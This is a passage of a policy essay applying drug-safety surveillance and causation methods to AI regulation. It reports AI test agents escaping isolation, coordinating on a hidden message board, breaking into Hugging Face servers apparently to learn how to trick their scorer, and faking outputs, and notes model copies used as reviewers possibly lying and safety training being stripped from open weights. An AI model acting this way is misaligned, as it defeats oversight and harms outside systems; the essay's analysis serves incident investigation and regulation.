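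California would probably not have required Anthropic to report the break-ins by Claude models during its tests, since there is no sign that the break-ins injured anyone or did damage on that scale. The European code mentions cyberattacks, so it might well have covered them if they counted as serious. Even then, the deadline starts when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic took about three months to find the first break-ins, and a five-day limit on reporting would not have shortened that delay.

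Another gap showed in 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government would want to know about such an intrusion at once, but the disclosure came after a delay. If nobody was injured, California's law would not have required OpenAI to tell the state, let alone Australia. Australia's data breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, and gives it 30 days to assess a suspected breach. That organisation can't start assessing an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the developer may have the only record of what the agent did.

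A better rule would require a developer whose model enters an outside system without permission to notify the system's owner within a day or two of finding out, even if no one has been harmed. The rule would also need to make developers look for such intrusions. Drug regulators require companies to monitor their products' safety continually, because a deadline that starts with discovery otherwise rewards a company for not checking.

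### What usage logs contain

AI developers have far better data than drug companies in one respect. A company that sells tablets doesn't know who took them, at what dose, or what happened next. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record nearly every request, every answer and every command the model issues. Because it also knows how many tasks users gave the model, a number missing from spontaneous reporting, it can calculate how often a recorded harm occurs.

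The methods in this section would also be easier to apply to AI models than to medicines. A developer could compare the same customers' accounts in the weeks before and after they switched to a new model, as in a self-controlled study, and could run a sequential test every hour on the count of unauthorised actions. With medicines, a diagnosis can take months to reach the database.

Developers rely on automated monitors to find harm in their logs, but when harmful events are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million tasks a day involve a real attack, and that the monitor catches nine attacks out of ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. It will flag about 1,009 tasks, and only 9 of them will be attacks. A large company can have people review all the flagged tasks, but the number of flags doesn't measure harm, just as the number of drug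 reports doesn't.

Logs also do not record what happens after a conversation ends. Someone might ask a model for a harmless-looking piece of code and use it in an attack a month later. The developer would have a record only of the request, and the victim only of the attack. Spontaneous reports start with the injury and work backwards, so they can catch cases that the logs cannot. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer retains none of their data.

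Finally, regulators and outside researchers mostly cannot see the logs. They learn only what the developer chooses to publish or must report by law. FDA has worse data on any given patient than OpenAI has on any given user, but regulators and the public have much better access to the existing data on drugs than to the data on AI. Anyone can search the American and European drug databases, while California keeps its AI incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027.

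Models whose weights are public pose a separate problem because no central log of their use exists. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that rules built around large cloud companies would leave this use ungoverned. A regulator would have to rely on reports from victims and security firms. Harms would be under-reported, as they are in medicine, and the number of users would be even less certain.

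### Giving a regulator access

Several proposals would bring AI closer to the medical system. The AI Now Institute sees the FDA's public database of adverse events as a useful precedent for AI incident reporting, partly because having to keep such records could change how companies develop models. It also notes that an AI product often combines components from several companies, so it may be hard to tell which was at fault. A useful report would therefore have to name the model, its version, the application built on it and the tools it was connected to, much as a drug report lists the patient's other medicines.

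In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute on applying FDA's methods to AI. They want a regulator with wide access to developers' information. Dunlop also argues that the regulator can't be solely responsible for noticing harm, since people with bad intentions will not label what they produce. He suggests something like the trusted flaggers who alert social media companies to harmful posts. California has taken a small step in this direction by letting the public report critical incidents.

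There is some evidence that a regulator should do its own analysis of the data. In a European pilot between 2018 and 2025, drug companies and regulators both searched a shared database for signals. According to the European Medicines Agency, the companies sent regulators 61 standalone notifications, and only one led to a confirmed signal. The regulators' own searches produced far more. Companies could also raise concerns in other ways, so the notifications may not include everything they found.

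The technology for monitoring AI use mostly exists. Ansari examined 20 ways of governing models while they are running and judged that 15 already have a basis in products that major providers sell. He also found that none would be adequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to hide something. A regulator could get some independent evidence from cloud companies, which can keep records of who uses their computers even when another firm developed the model.

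Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users, unlike monitoring a model's training, and that the law on query monitoring is underdeveloped. A government agency that could read everyone's conversations would also be dangerous, and people who feared it might move to models that nobody monitors.

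Sentinel suggests a partial answer. A regulator does not need to read conversations to learn how often a model tries to enter systems without permission. It could send developers a standard query to run on their own logs and receive totals by model and week, with very small groups left out. It would ask for the records of a particular case only after a serious incident, and would need a court order if those records identified a user.

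The weak point is that an AI developer would run the query on records of its own product. In Sentinel, insurers and health systems hold the records, and they gain nothing by making a drug look safe. For the regulator to have much reason to believe the developer's count, however precise, an independent auditor would have to check that the developer had run the query on all its logs and had not quietly redefined an attack. The auditor could perhaps do this by planting known test cases and seeing whether they appeared in the totals.

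## Deciding whether the product caused the harm, and what to do

Once surveillance has produced a safety signal, someone has to judge whether the product caused the harm, often without knowing how it could have. They also have to decide whether people should keep using the product while that question is open.

### Judging a single case

Suppose a woman's liver becomes inflamed three weeks after she starts a new drug. To judge whether the drug caused it, doctors ask whether the timing fits, whether she recovered after stopping the drug, whether the inflammation came back if she took the drug again, and whether something else, such as a virus or alcohol, could explain it.

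The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, turns ten such questions into a score. A reaction that starts after the drug adds 2 points, recovery on stopping adds 1, the lack of another likely cause adds 2, and laboratory confirmation adds 1. The woman would score 6, which counts as "probable". If the inflammation returned when she restarted the drug, her score would rise to 8, still below the 9 needed for "definite".

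Stopping and restarting a drug is a small experiment in which the patient is her own control, and it requires no theory of how the drug works. But doctors rarely restart a drug deliberately after a serious reaction, because a second one might kill the patient. The method also fails for events that stopping the drug can't reverse, such as a heart attack.

Assessors therefore also compare the number of cases with the number they would expect without the product. If users suffer a harm *R* times as often as they otherwise would, and the product adds cases rather than just bringing them forward, the share of users' cases that it caused is

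(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield made a type of bowel obstruction about 29 times as common in the two weeks after the first dose, so it caused about 97% of the cases in that period. A doctor could be nearly sure that the vaccine had caused the obstruction in any one of those babies. If a drug only doubles the rate of heart attacks, it causes half of the heart attacks among its users, and usually nobody can tell which ones.

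### Bradford Hill's considerations

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal:

- strength: how much more common the harm is among people exposed to the suspected cause
- consistency: whether different researchers find the association in different places and groups
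- specificity: whether the exposure is linked to one particular harm
- timing: whether the exposure came first
- gradient: whether more exposure brings more harm
- plausibility: whether a known mechanism could explain it
- coherence: whether a causal link would fit what else is known about the disease
- experiment: whether removing the exposure reduces the harm
- analogy: whether something similar is known to cause a similar harm

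Hill set no threshold for inferring causation, and he did not require plausibility, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. That makes his list useful for products whose workings are uncertain, but two honest assessors can still disagree when using it. Strength, gradient and experiment should probably count most when nobody knows the mechanism, because they are the hardest to attribute to other causes.

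### Responses, from a study to a withdrawal

Regulators and companies can respond in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

1. **Study.** They run a trial or search medical records while sales continue.
2. **Warning.** They change the label or write to doctors.
3. **Restriction.** They limit who may get the product, or require tests.
4. **Suspension.** They stop its use while they investigate.
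5. **Withdrawal.** They take it off the market.

Warnings are easy to issue, but they often change little. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain illnesses or taking certain other medicines. In 1998 FDA strengthened the warning against prescribing it to these patients. Walter Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after the change. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by about two percentage points at each site, from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28% and from 60% to 58%. The manufacturer stopped ordinary US sales in 2000.

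### Acting before causation is proved

Waiting for proof is a decision too, since people go on using the product. Let *p* be the probability that the product causes the harm, *H* the harm it would do during a pause if it does, and *B* the benefit that users would lose by going without it. Pausing is better if

*p* × *H* > *B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ *H*.

Suppose a drug is suspected of killing patients and, if the suspicion is right, will kill 100 people next month. Pausing it for that month would lead to 10 deaths, because other treatments are nearly as good. A pause is then worthwhile if the probability that the drug is killing people is above 10%. If a pause would instead lead to 200 deaths, it would be a mistake even if everyone were certain that the drug was killing people.

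Hill similarly thought that relatively slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong, but that only very strong evidence would justify making people give up smoking or fats and sugar.

He may have underestimated the harm of wrongly restricting a drug for morning sickness. In 1983 the maker of Bendectin, one such drug, stopped selling it while facing lawsuits that claimed it caused birth defects. Large studies did not support the claim. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose after sales stopped, and the FDA did not approve the same combination of ingredients again until 2013. So *B* should include the harm from a pause that lasts much longer than it should.

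### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. About 6.8 million people in the United States had received it. Six of them, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection, and one had died.

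Estimates of the rate of such brain clots ranged from about 2 to 16 per million people a year. At those rates, between 0.5 and 4 cases would be expected by chance among 6.8 million people in two weeks, and six would not be very surprising. But in earlier records, only about 8% of patients with these clots also had low platelets. At most about 0.35 cases with both conditions would therefore be expected, so six were strong evidence against chance as the explanation.

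European doctors had already seen the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also used a modified adenovirus. Researchers had found platelet-activating antibodies in those patients, but they did not know why the vaccine provoked these antibodies.

The pause caused fairly little disruption, because two other vaccines already supplied more than 95% of US doses. It also gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

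Over the next ten days, confirmed cases rose to 15, all in women, three of whom had died. The CDC estimated the effects of a million doses in two age groups.

| Women vaccinated | Clotting cases caused | COVID-19 deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 49 | 7 | 6 |
| Aged 50 and over | 1 | 394 |

The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, about three per million doses, and nine were fatal. In May 2022 FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

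A poll soon after the pause found that fewer than half of US adults were confident in the vaccine's safety, though reports of the clots might have caused much of that loss of confidence even without a pause. The pause still looks right for the United States. In a country with no other vaccine, the same six cases would have justified a warning but probably not a pause.

### Vioxx

In May 1999, FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had designed to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older drugs. In a trial of 8,076 patients published in November 2000, patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. However, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, and the published article included only 17 of the 20.

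Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that Vioxx was harmless. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out directly, but the size of the difference made it doubtful. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for all of it, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. An effect as large as aspirin's would make heart attacks at most 1.5 times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. The observed ratio was 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 15.

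The other explanation was that Vioxx itself could cause heart attacks. Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist, had suggested that drugs like Vioxx suppress a substance that restrains clotting while sparing one that promotes it. Both explanations were plausible, so the sensible next step was a large trial designed to measure heart attacks, but Merck did not run one. In April 2002 FDA added the earlier trial's heart findings to the label.

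Evidence that Vioxx caused harm came from a trial testing whether it prevents growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rate on Vioxx was 1.92 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) pooled the earlier trials and found that, by the end of 2000, the results already showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on the comparison treatments. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That averages 16,000 to 26,000 cases for each year on the market, though the estimate is uncertain because it applies trial results to ordinary patients. Patients would have lost little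 during a pause, because they could have taken an older painkiller with a medicine to protect the stomach.

Vioxx therefore probably injured over a thousand times as many Americans as the vaccine's clots did, yet the authorities reacted far faster to the clots. Six cases of a strange illness in young women stand out in a way that extra heart attacks among older people with arthritis don't. At a ratio of 1.92, the drug would have caused slightly less than half of its users' heart attacks, so no doctor could have told which ones it caused.

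Harm from AI models can take either form. If an AI agent breaks into a company on its own, the event is strange enough to attract attention. If criminals with access to a model commit 20% more frauds than they otherwise would, one in six of their frauds is due to the model, and the victims cannot tell which.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran copies of the models as agents, which work on computers by themselves, and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Some got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied some private data.

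Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins while responding to the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

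OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before 27 June, a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but decided to let the test continue. No customer depended on the test, so *B* was close to zero, and even a small probability of harm would have justified stopping it.

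### What investigators learned about the cause

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

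The evidence about what triggered the agents' behavior matches several of Hill's considerations. The strongest evidence involves tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

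There was also a gradient, since agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI accidentally restarted the exposure when it replaced the affected server on 6 July, which wiped an earlier message board, and resumed its tests the next day. The agents had built another board by the end of 8 July.

METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

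Much less is known about how training produced this behaviour, a question METR had agreed to leave out of its investigation. OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned limits, and agents probed those limits more often as one training run went on. This makes training a plausible cause, but other things about the model changed during the same run. Training the model again without those cases would be a better test. METR has called for investigators to be able to make such comparisons, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

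OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the findings, though METR says the report notes every important removal. A more unusual weakness is that the researchers relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material because there was too much to read. METR found that the copies were often biased towards the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that the copies had lied. Agents had also faked outputs in at least 7% of the records, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

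### Running the model again

Investigators of an AI incident can run the model again with one condition changed, an advantage over drug regulators that AI testers also have. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task. Its research set-up used short, generic instructions. When OpenAI substituted the instructions and software from its commercial products, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level, though OpenAI calls this result preliminary. A drop that large puts *R* at 100 or more, and the formula then implies that at least 99% of the attempted break-ins in the research set-up would not have happened in the commercial one.

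The model may still have been a cause. When an ordinary dose of lithium poisons a patient with weak kidneys, both the dose and the kidneys are causes, and changing either would have prevented the harm. Similarly, a model with better training might have stayed within its limits in the research set-up too. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear which change mattered.

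Reproducing the real event is harder than running such a test. OpenAI has rebuilt the systems that the agents exploited. Hundreds of agents influenced one another, so running one alone would leave out a large part of the cause, and running them all again might produce a quite different result. OpenAI had also restricted access to the research model, so METR could not run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but without some secure way to use it, investigators lose the main advantage of investigating software.

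The agents' written reasoning often includes a motive, but investigators should treat it as a hypothesis to test, because models don't always write down what influences them. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In one example that OpenAI published, an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face might be outside its task, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. To test whether that message caused the attack, investigators could remove it, run the model again many times, and see whether it still attacks.

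### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI acted before it understood the cause. On 20 July it blocked the test that had led to the attack, and by 25 July it had stopped training or running the research model and others derived from it. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol in public use. That decision is defensible if the commercial safeguards work as well as OpenAI's preliminary results suggest, but customers had to rely on the company's own assessment.

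The company then also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this pause lasted two weeks. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer while it tried smaller runs and checked its safeguards, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call had needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule is a good one for internal tests, where a false alarm wastes little more than computing time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying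 this attack.

OpenAI made all these halts voluntarily. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As written, the bill would probably not have applied here.

### Recalling a model

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, pharmacies and patients still had tablets, and patients had to hear the news and stop taking them. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off every customer within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

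Even so, a developer has to know where all the copies are. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down the whole family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version in light use. And switching a model off quickly helps only if someone notices the harm. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it did not connect them to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

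A developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. After a serious harm, the developer can study the problem and warn people but cannot restrict, suspend or withdraw the model.

Suppose that a model, if dangerous, would lead to one serious attack a day. If its developer hosts it, takes 30 days to notice the problem and withdraws it a day later, there will be 31 attacks. If the developer instead publishes the weights and people use them for two years, there will be 730, about 24 times as many. To keep the expected number of attacks the same, a regulator that would accept a 5% chance that the hosted model is dangerous should accept only about a 0.2% chance for the published one.

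The evidence required before each kind of release should reflect this difference.

| Kind of release | How fast the developer can stop it | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test with safeguards off | Minutes, if someone is watching | Proof that the isolation holds, live monitoring and a rule for stopping |
| Hosted, for a few vetted users | Hours | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of the users' own security |
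| Hosted, for the public | Hours, at a higher cost to customers | Determined attacks on the safeguards, and a rehearsal of switching the model off |
| Published weights | Never completely | Tests by skilled attackers who have removed the safeguards and retrained the model |

A developer could also host a model for some months before publishing its weights. Surveillance during that time would reveal failures in ordinary use, but not what criminals could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

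The best argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can then run the model, repeat the developer's experiments and look for causes the developer missed. METR could not do this with OpenAI's research model. Publishing also adds little danger if an equally capable model is already freely available. Both points favour publishing models that are well behind the frontier. For the most capable models, a developer could instead let independent researchers run the model on secure servers, which would provide much of the benefit and still allow the developer to withdraw the model.

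## Products that change after approval

A developer can replace a hosted model within hours, as quickly as it can switch one off. This complicates regulation because trial evidence applies to the version tested. After a change, someone has to decide how much of that evidence still holds, and if nobody knows how the product works, they can't determine this from its design.

Even a small change to an approved medicine can affect its safety. Eprex, a protein that treats anaemia in people with kidney disease, had been on sale in Europe for about a decade when its manufacturer replaced a stabilising ingredient in 1998, leaving the active protein unchanged. Some patients then developed antibodies against both the drug and their body's own version of the protein, and almost stopped making red blood cells. Charles Bennett and colleagues (2004) counted 175 such cases with Eprex by April 2004, against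 5 with Epogen, a US version of the drug. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

US rules classify changes to a drug's manufacturing by risk. A company needs FDA's advance approval for a major change but only has to list a minor one in its annual report.

Software changes far more often. Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Most authorised AI devices learn when the company retrains them and releases a new version, not from each patient. But a device can get worse even if nobody changes its software, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner.

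### Approving changes in advance

FDA lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get some changes approved before making them. The company describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews as part of the application to sell the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application for each. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced an edition from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

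1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the specifications the device should meet afterwards. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), about a similar draft for all devices, adds that the company should give a reason for each change.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. For an AI device, it covers how the company manages data, retrains the model, evaluates performance and delivers the update. The company must fix the pass marks beforehand.
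3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA intends plans to cover specific changes, so a plan to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The FDA Group, a consultancy, appears to list fixes for safety problems, new patient populations and most changes that need new clinical data as poor candidates for a plan.

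### Retraining a tool that reads brain scans

A hypothetical tool flags bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The version the FDA authorised found 92% of bleeds. The company wants to retrain it every three months on images from newer scanners.

The description would cover this retraining but not changes such as detecting tumours or reading children's scans. Under the protocol, the company would test each new version on 500 scans that show bleeding, from hospitals that supplied no training data. It could release the version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds found was above 88%. A similar limit would apply to false alarms. In the impact assessment, the company might identify a risk that the tool improves on new scanners but gets worse on old ones, and could address it by setting a separate limit for each type.

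| Bleeds found | Share | 95% confidence interval | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 of 500 | 91% | 88.5% to 93.5% | Release the new version under the plan |
| 445 of 500 | 89% | 86.3% to 91.7% | Keep the old version, or submit a new application |
| 182 of 200 | 91% | 87.0% to 95.0% | The same, unless a larger test succeeds |

The third result fails only because the test was too small. This is useful because if the company only had to find no significant difference from the old version, a small test would help it pass, since small tests rarely find significant differences.

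The limit also has to stay fixed. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the one before, twelve updates over three years could take the tool from 92% to 80% without breaking the rule. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) simulated several policies for approving updates and found that this gradual decline regularly occurred under policies that did not control the overall error rate.

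Repeated attempts also weaken the protocol. If the company tests 20 versions on fresh scans, and each really finds only 88% of bleeds, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should limit the number of attempts or make the pass mark stricter with each one.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 were not using change control plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

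### How much monitoring the devices get

A plan covers changes the company makes. Detecting changes in the scanners or the patients requires monitoring the device in use, and there is little public evidence that this happens. A 2024 review of FDA's public documents on 692 AI-enabled devices, authorised between 1995 and 2023, found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

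This figure is the share of devices whose public documents include such a study, though people sometimes cite it as the share with a surveillance plan. Companies may have monitored some of the other devices without saying so in those documents, and every manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

The evidence from before release is also thin, which makes the lack of monitoring more worrying. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 authorised devices and could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the devices. epocrates points out that this count misses any studies manufacturers never disclosed. Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence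 in stages, ending with trials of patient outcomes at several hospitals after a device is on sale.

Another review found 489 adverse event reports for 691 devices, nearly all of them about malfunctions. This is only slightly reassuring, because if a tool and a doctor both miss a small bleed, nobody may ever find out that the tool was wrong.

FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after release, but *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) reports that FDA considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more. The Paragon Health Institute, the think tank that published the paper, proposes two kinds of monitoring. Health systems would periodically retest devices without seeing the company's code, and the company would not see their patients' data. For devices whose workings make their outputs unpredictable, hospitals would also track performance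 in everyday care. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association has asked FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address shortages of money and infrastructure.

A hospital monitoring the brain-scan tool would need about 370 scans that show bleeding to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 87% in the share of bleeds the tool finds. If one scan in 20 shows bleeding, the hospital would need about 7,400 scans in total. At 100 scans a day, that would take two and a half months, and the next version would almost be due by then. Hospitals would therefore have to pool their results. Radiologists would also have to read some scans before seeing the tool's answer, so that its mistakes could not influence the readings used to check it.

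### When one tool has many uses

These calculations assume that the tool has one purpose. How device law treats a product depends on its intended use, the purpose for which a company offers it. This also determines which patients belong in a trial and what the pass mark should measure. A generative AI tool, which produces new text or images, can summarise a consultation and then suggest a diagnosis when a doctor asks for one. The UK's AI Airlock, where companies and MHRA test ways of regulating the companies' products, found that generative devices without guardrails start to perform tasks beyond their original purpose. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists managing intended purpose over a product's life among the main challenges for the seven technologies in the Airlock's second phase.

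In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, describes the approach as competency-based. The FDA is considering whether to compare some devices with qualified clinicians doing similar tasks, according to HLTH (2026). Manufacturers might also have to retest their products periodically and have clinicians review samples of real outputs.

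This is a sensible response to a product with too many possible outputs to test, but the comparison with doctors has limits. A medical exam can sample a small part of what a doctor needs to know because people who pass tend to share many other abilities. An AI model can do well on the exam and fail at something that any doctor would find easy. Doctors also make different mistakes, whereas an update can introduce the same mistake into every copy of a model at once. Retesting a model every few years, like renewing a licence, would be far too slow.

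FDA has also suggested that developers of general-purpose models could give it information in confidence about their training methods and known limitations. This would help when a medical company builds its product on another firm's model. It would help more if the developer also had to warn FDA before changing the model, since the medical company might not know its product was about to behave differently.

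### Proposals from Britain, doctors and a former commissioner

In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed changes to the UK's rules in *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). One of its 44 recommendations is to adopt change control plans like the FDA's, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The commission also wants staged authorisations, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until it had proved safe enough for fuller authorisation.

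techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that the commission suggests regulating each medical function of a multi-use product separately. MHRA already does something like this for software that listens to consultations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that some products meant only to transcribe and summarise are not regulated as medical devices. Regulating by function works if the company can block the other functions. If a doctor can get a diagnosis from a note-taking tool just by asking, the limit the regulator approved exists mainly in the instructions for use.

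The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the law has not changed yet.

The American Medical Association wants FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk, protecting patients while supporting responsible innovation. Under the association's 2023 principles, scrutiny should be proportionate to the harm a system might cause. This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't avoid the intended-use problem, because the risk of a generative tool depends on what doctors use it for.

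Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, criticised the agency's recent policies in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (Gottlieb, 2025). MedTech Dive reports that he wants FDA to return to an older reading of a 2016 law, which would reduce review before release by exempting more of the software that helps doctors make decisions. It also notes that he sits on the board of Tempus AI, a company in this field. FDA has since moved in his direction, relaxing its requirements for such software on 6 January 2026. Goodman and Morgan (2026) report this change with some concern in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*.

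The law exempts software only if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A doctor can check an opaque model's recommendation against the patient's records and published research, but can't check how the model reached it. The exemption is therefore easier to defend for a tool that cites evidence a doctor has time to read than for one that gives only a risk score.

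### Which changes to a frontier model could go ahead

A regulator of frontier models would have to handle both a great many uses and rapid change. Developers release new versions every few months. Between releases they revise the system instructions (standing text that guides a model's behavior), connect new tools, and let customers fine-tune models (train them further) on the customers' own examples.

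The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In AISI's tests, one added sentence greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attempts at supply-chain attacks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This effect largely disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but said it was for a security class.

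A plan could reasonably clear a change in advance if the model stays within conditions the developer has tested and the developer can reverse the change quickly.

| Change | Could a plan clear it? | Condition, or reason to reopen the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifiers or usage limits | Yes | Legitimate work still gets through |
| Revised system instructions | Usually | The new text passes a fixed set of safety tests and removes no safeguard |
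| A new tool | Only if it resembles tools already tested | Access to new kinds of outside system creates new ways to do harm |
| Fine-tuning by customers | Only on the developer's own service | The developer tests each resulting model and keeps its classifiers on |
| Small rounds of further training | Sometimes | A comparison with the approved version shows no important loss |
| A new model, or one that reaches a higher capability threshold | No | Earlier tests may say little about it |

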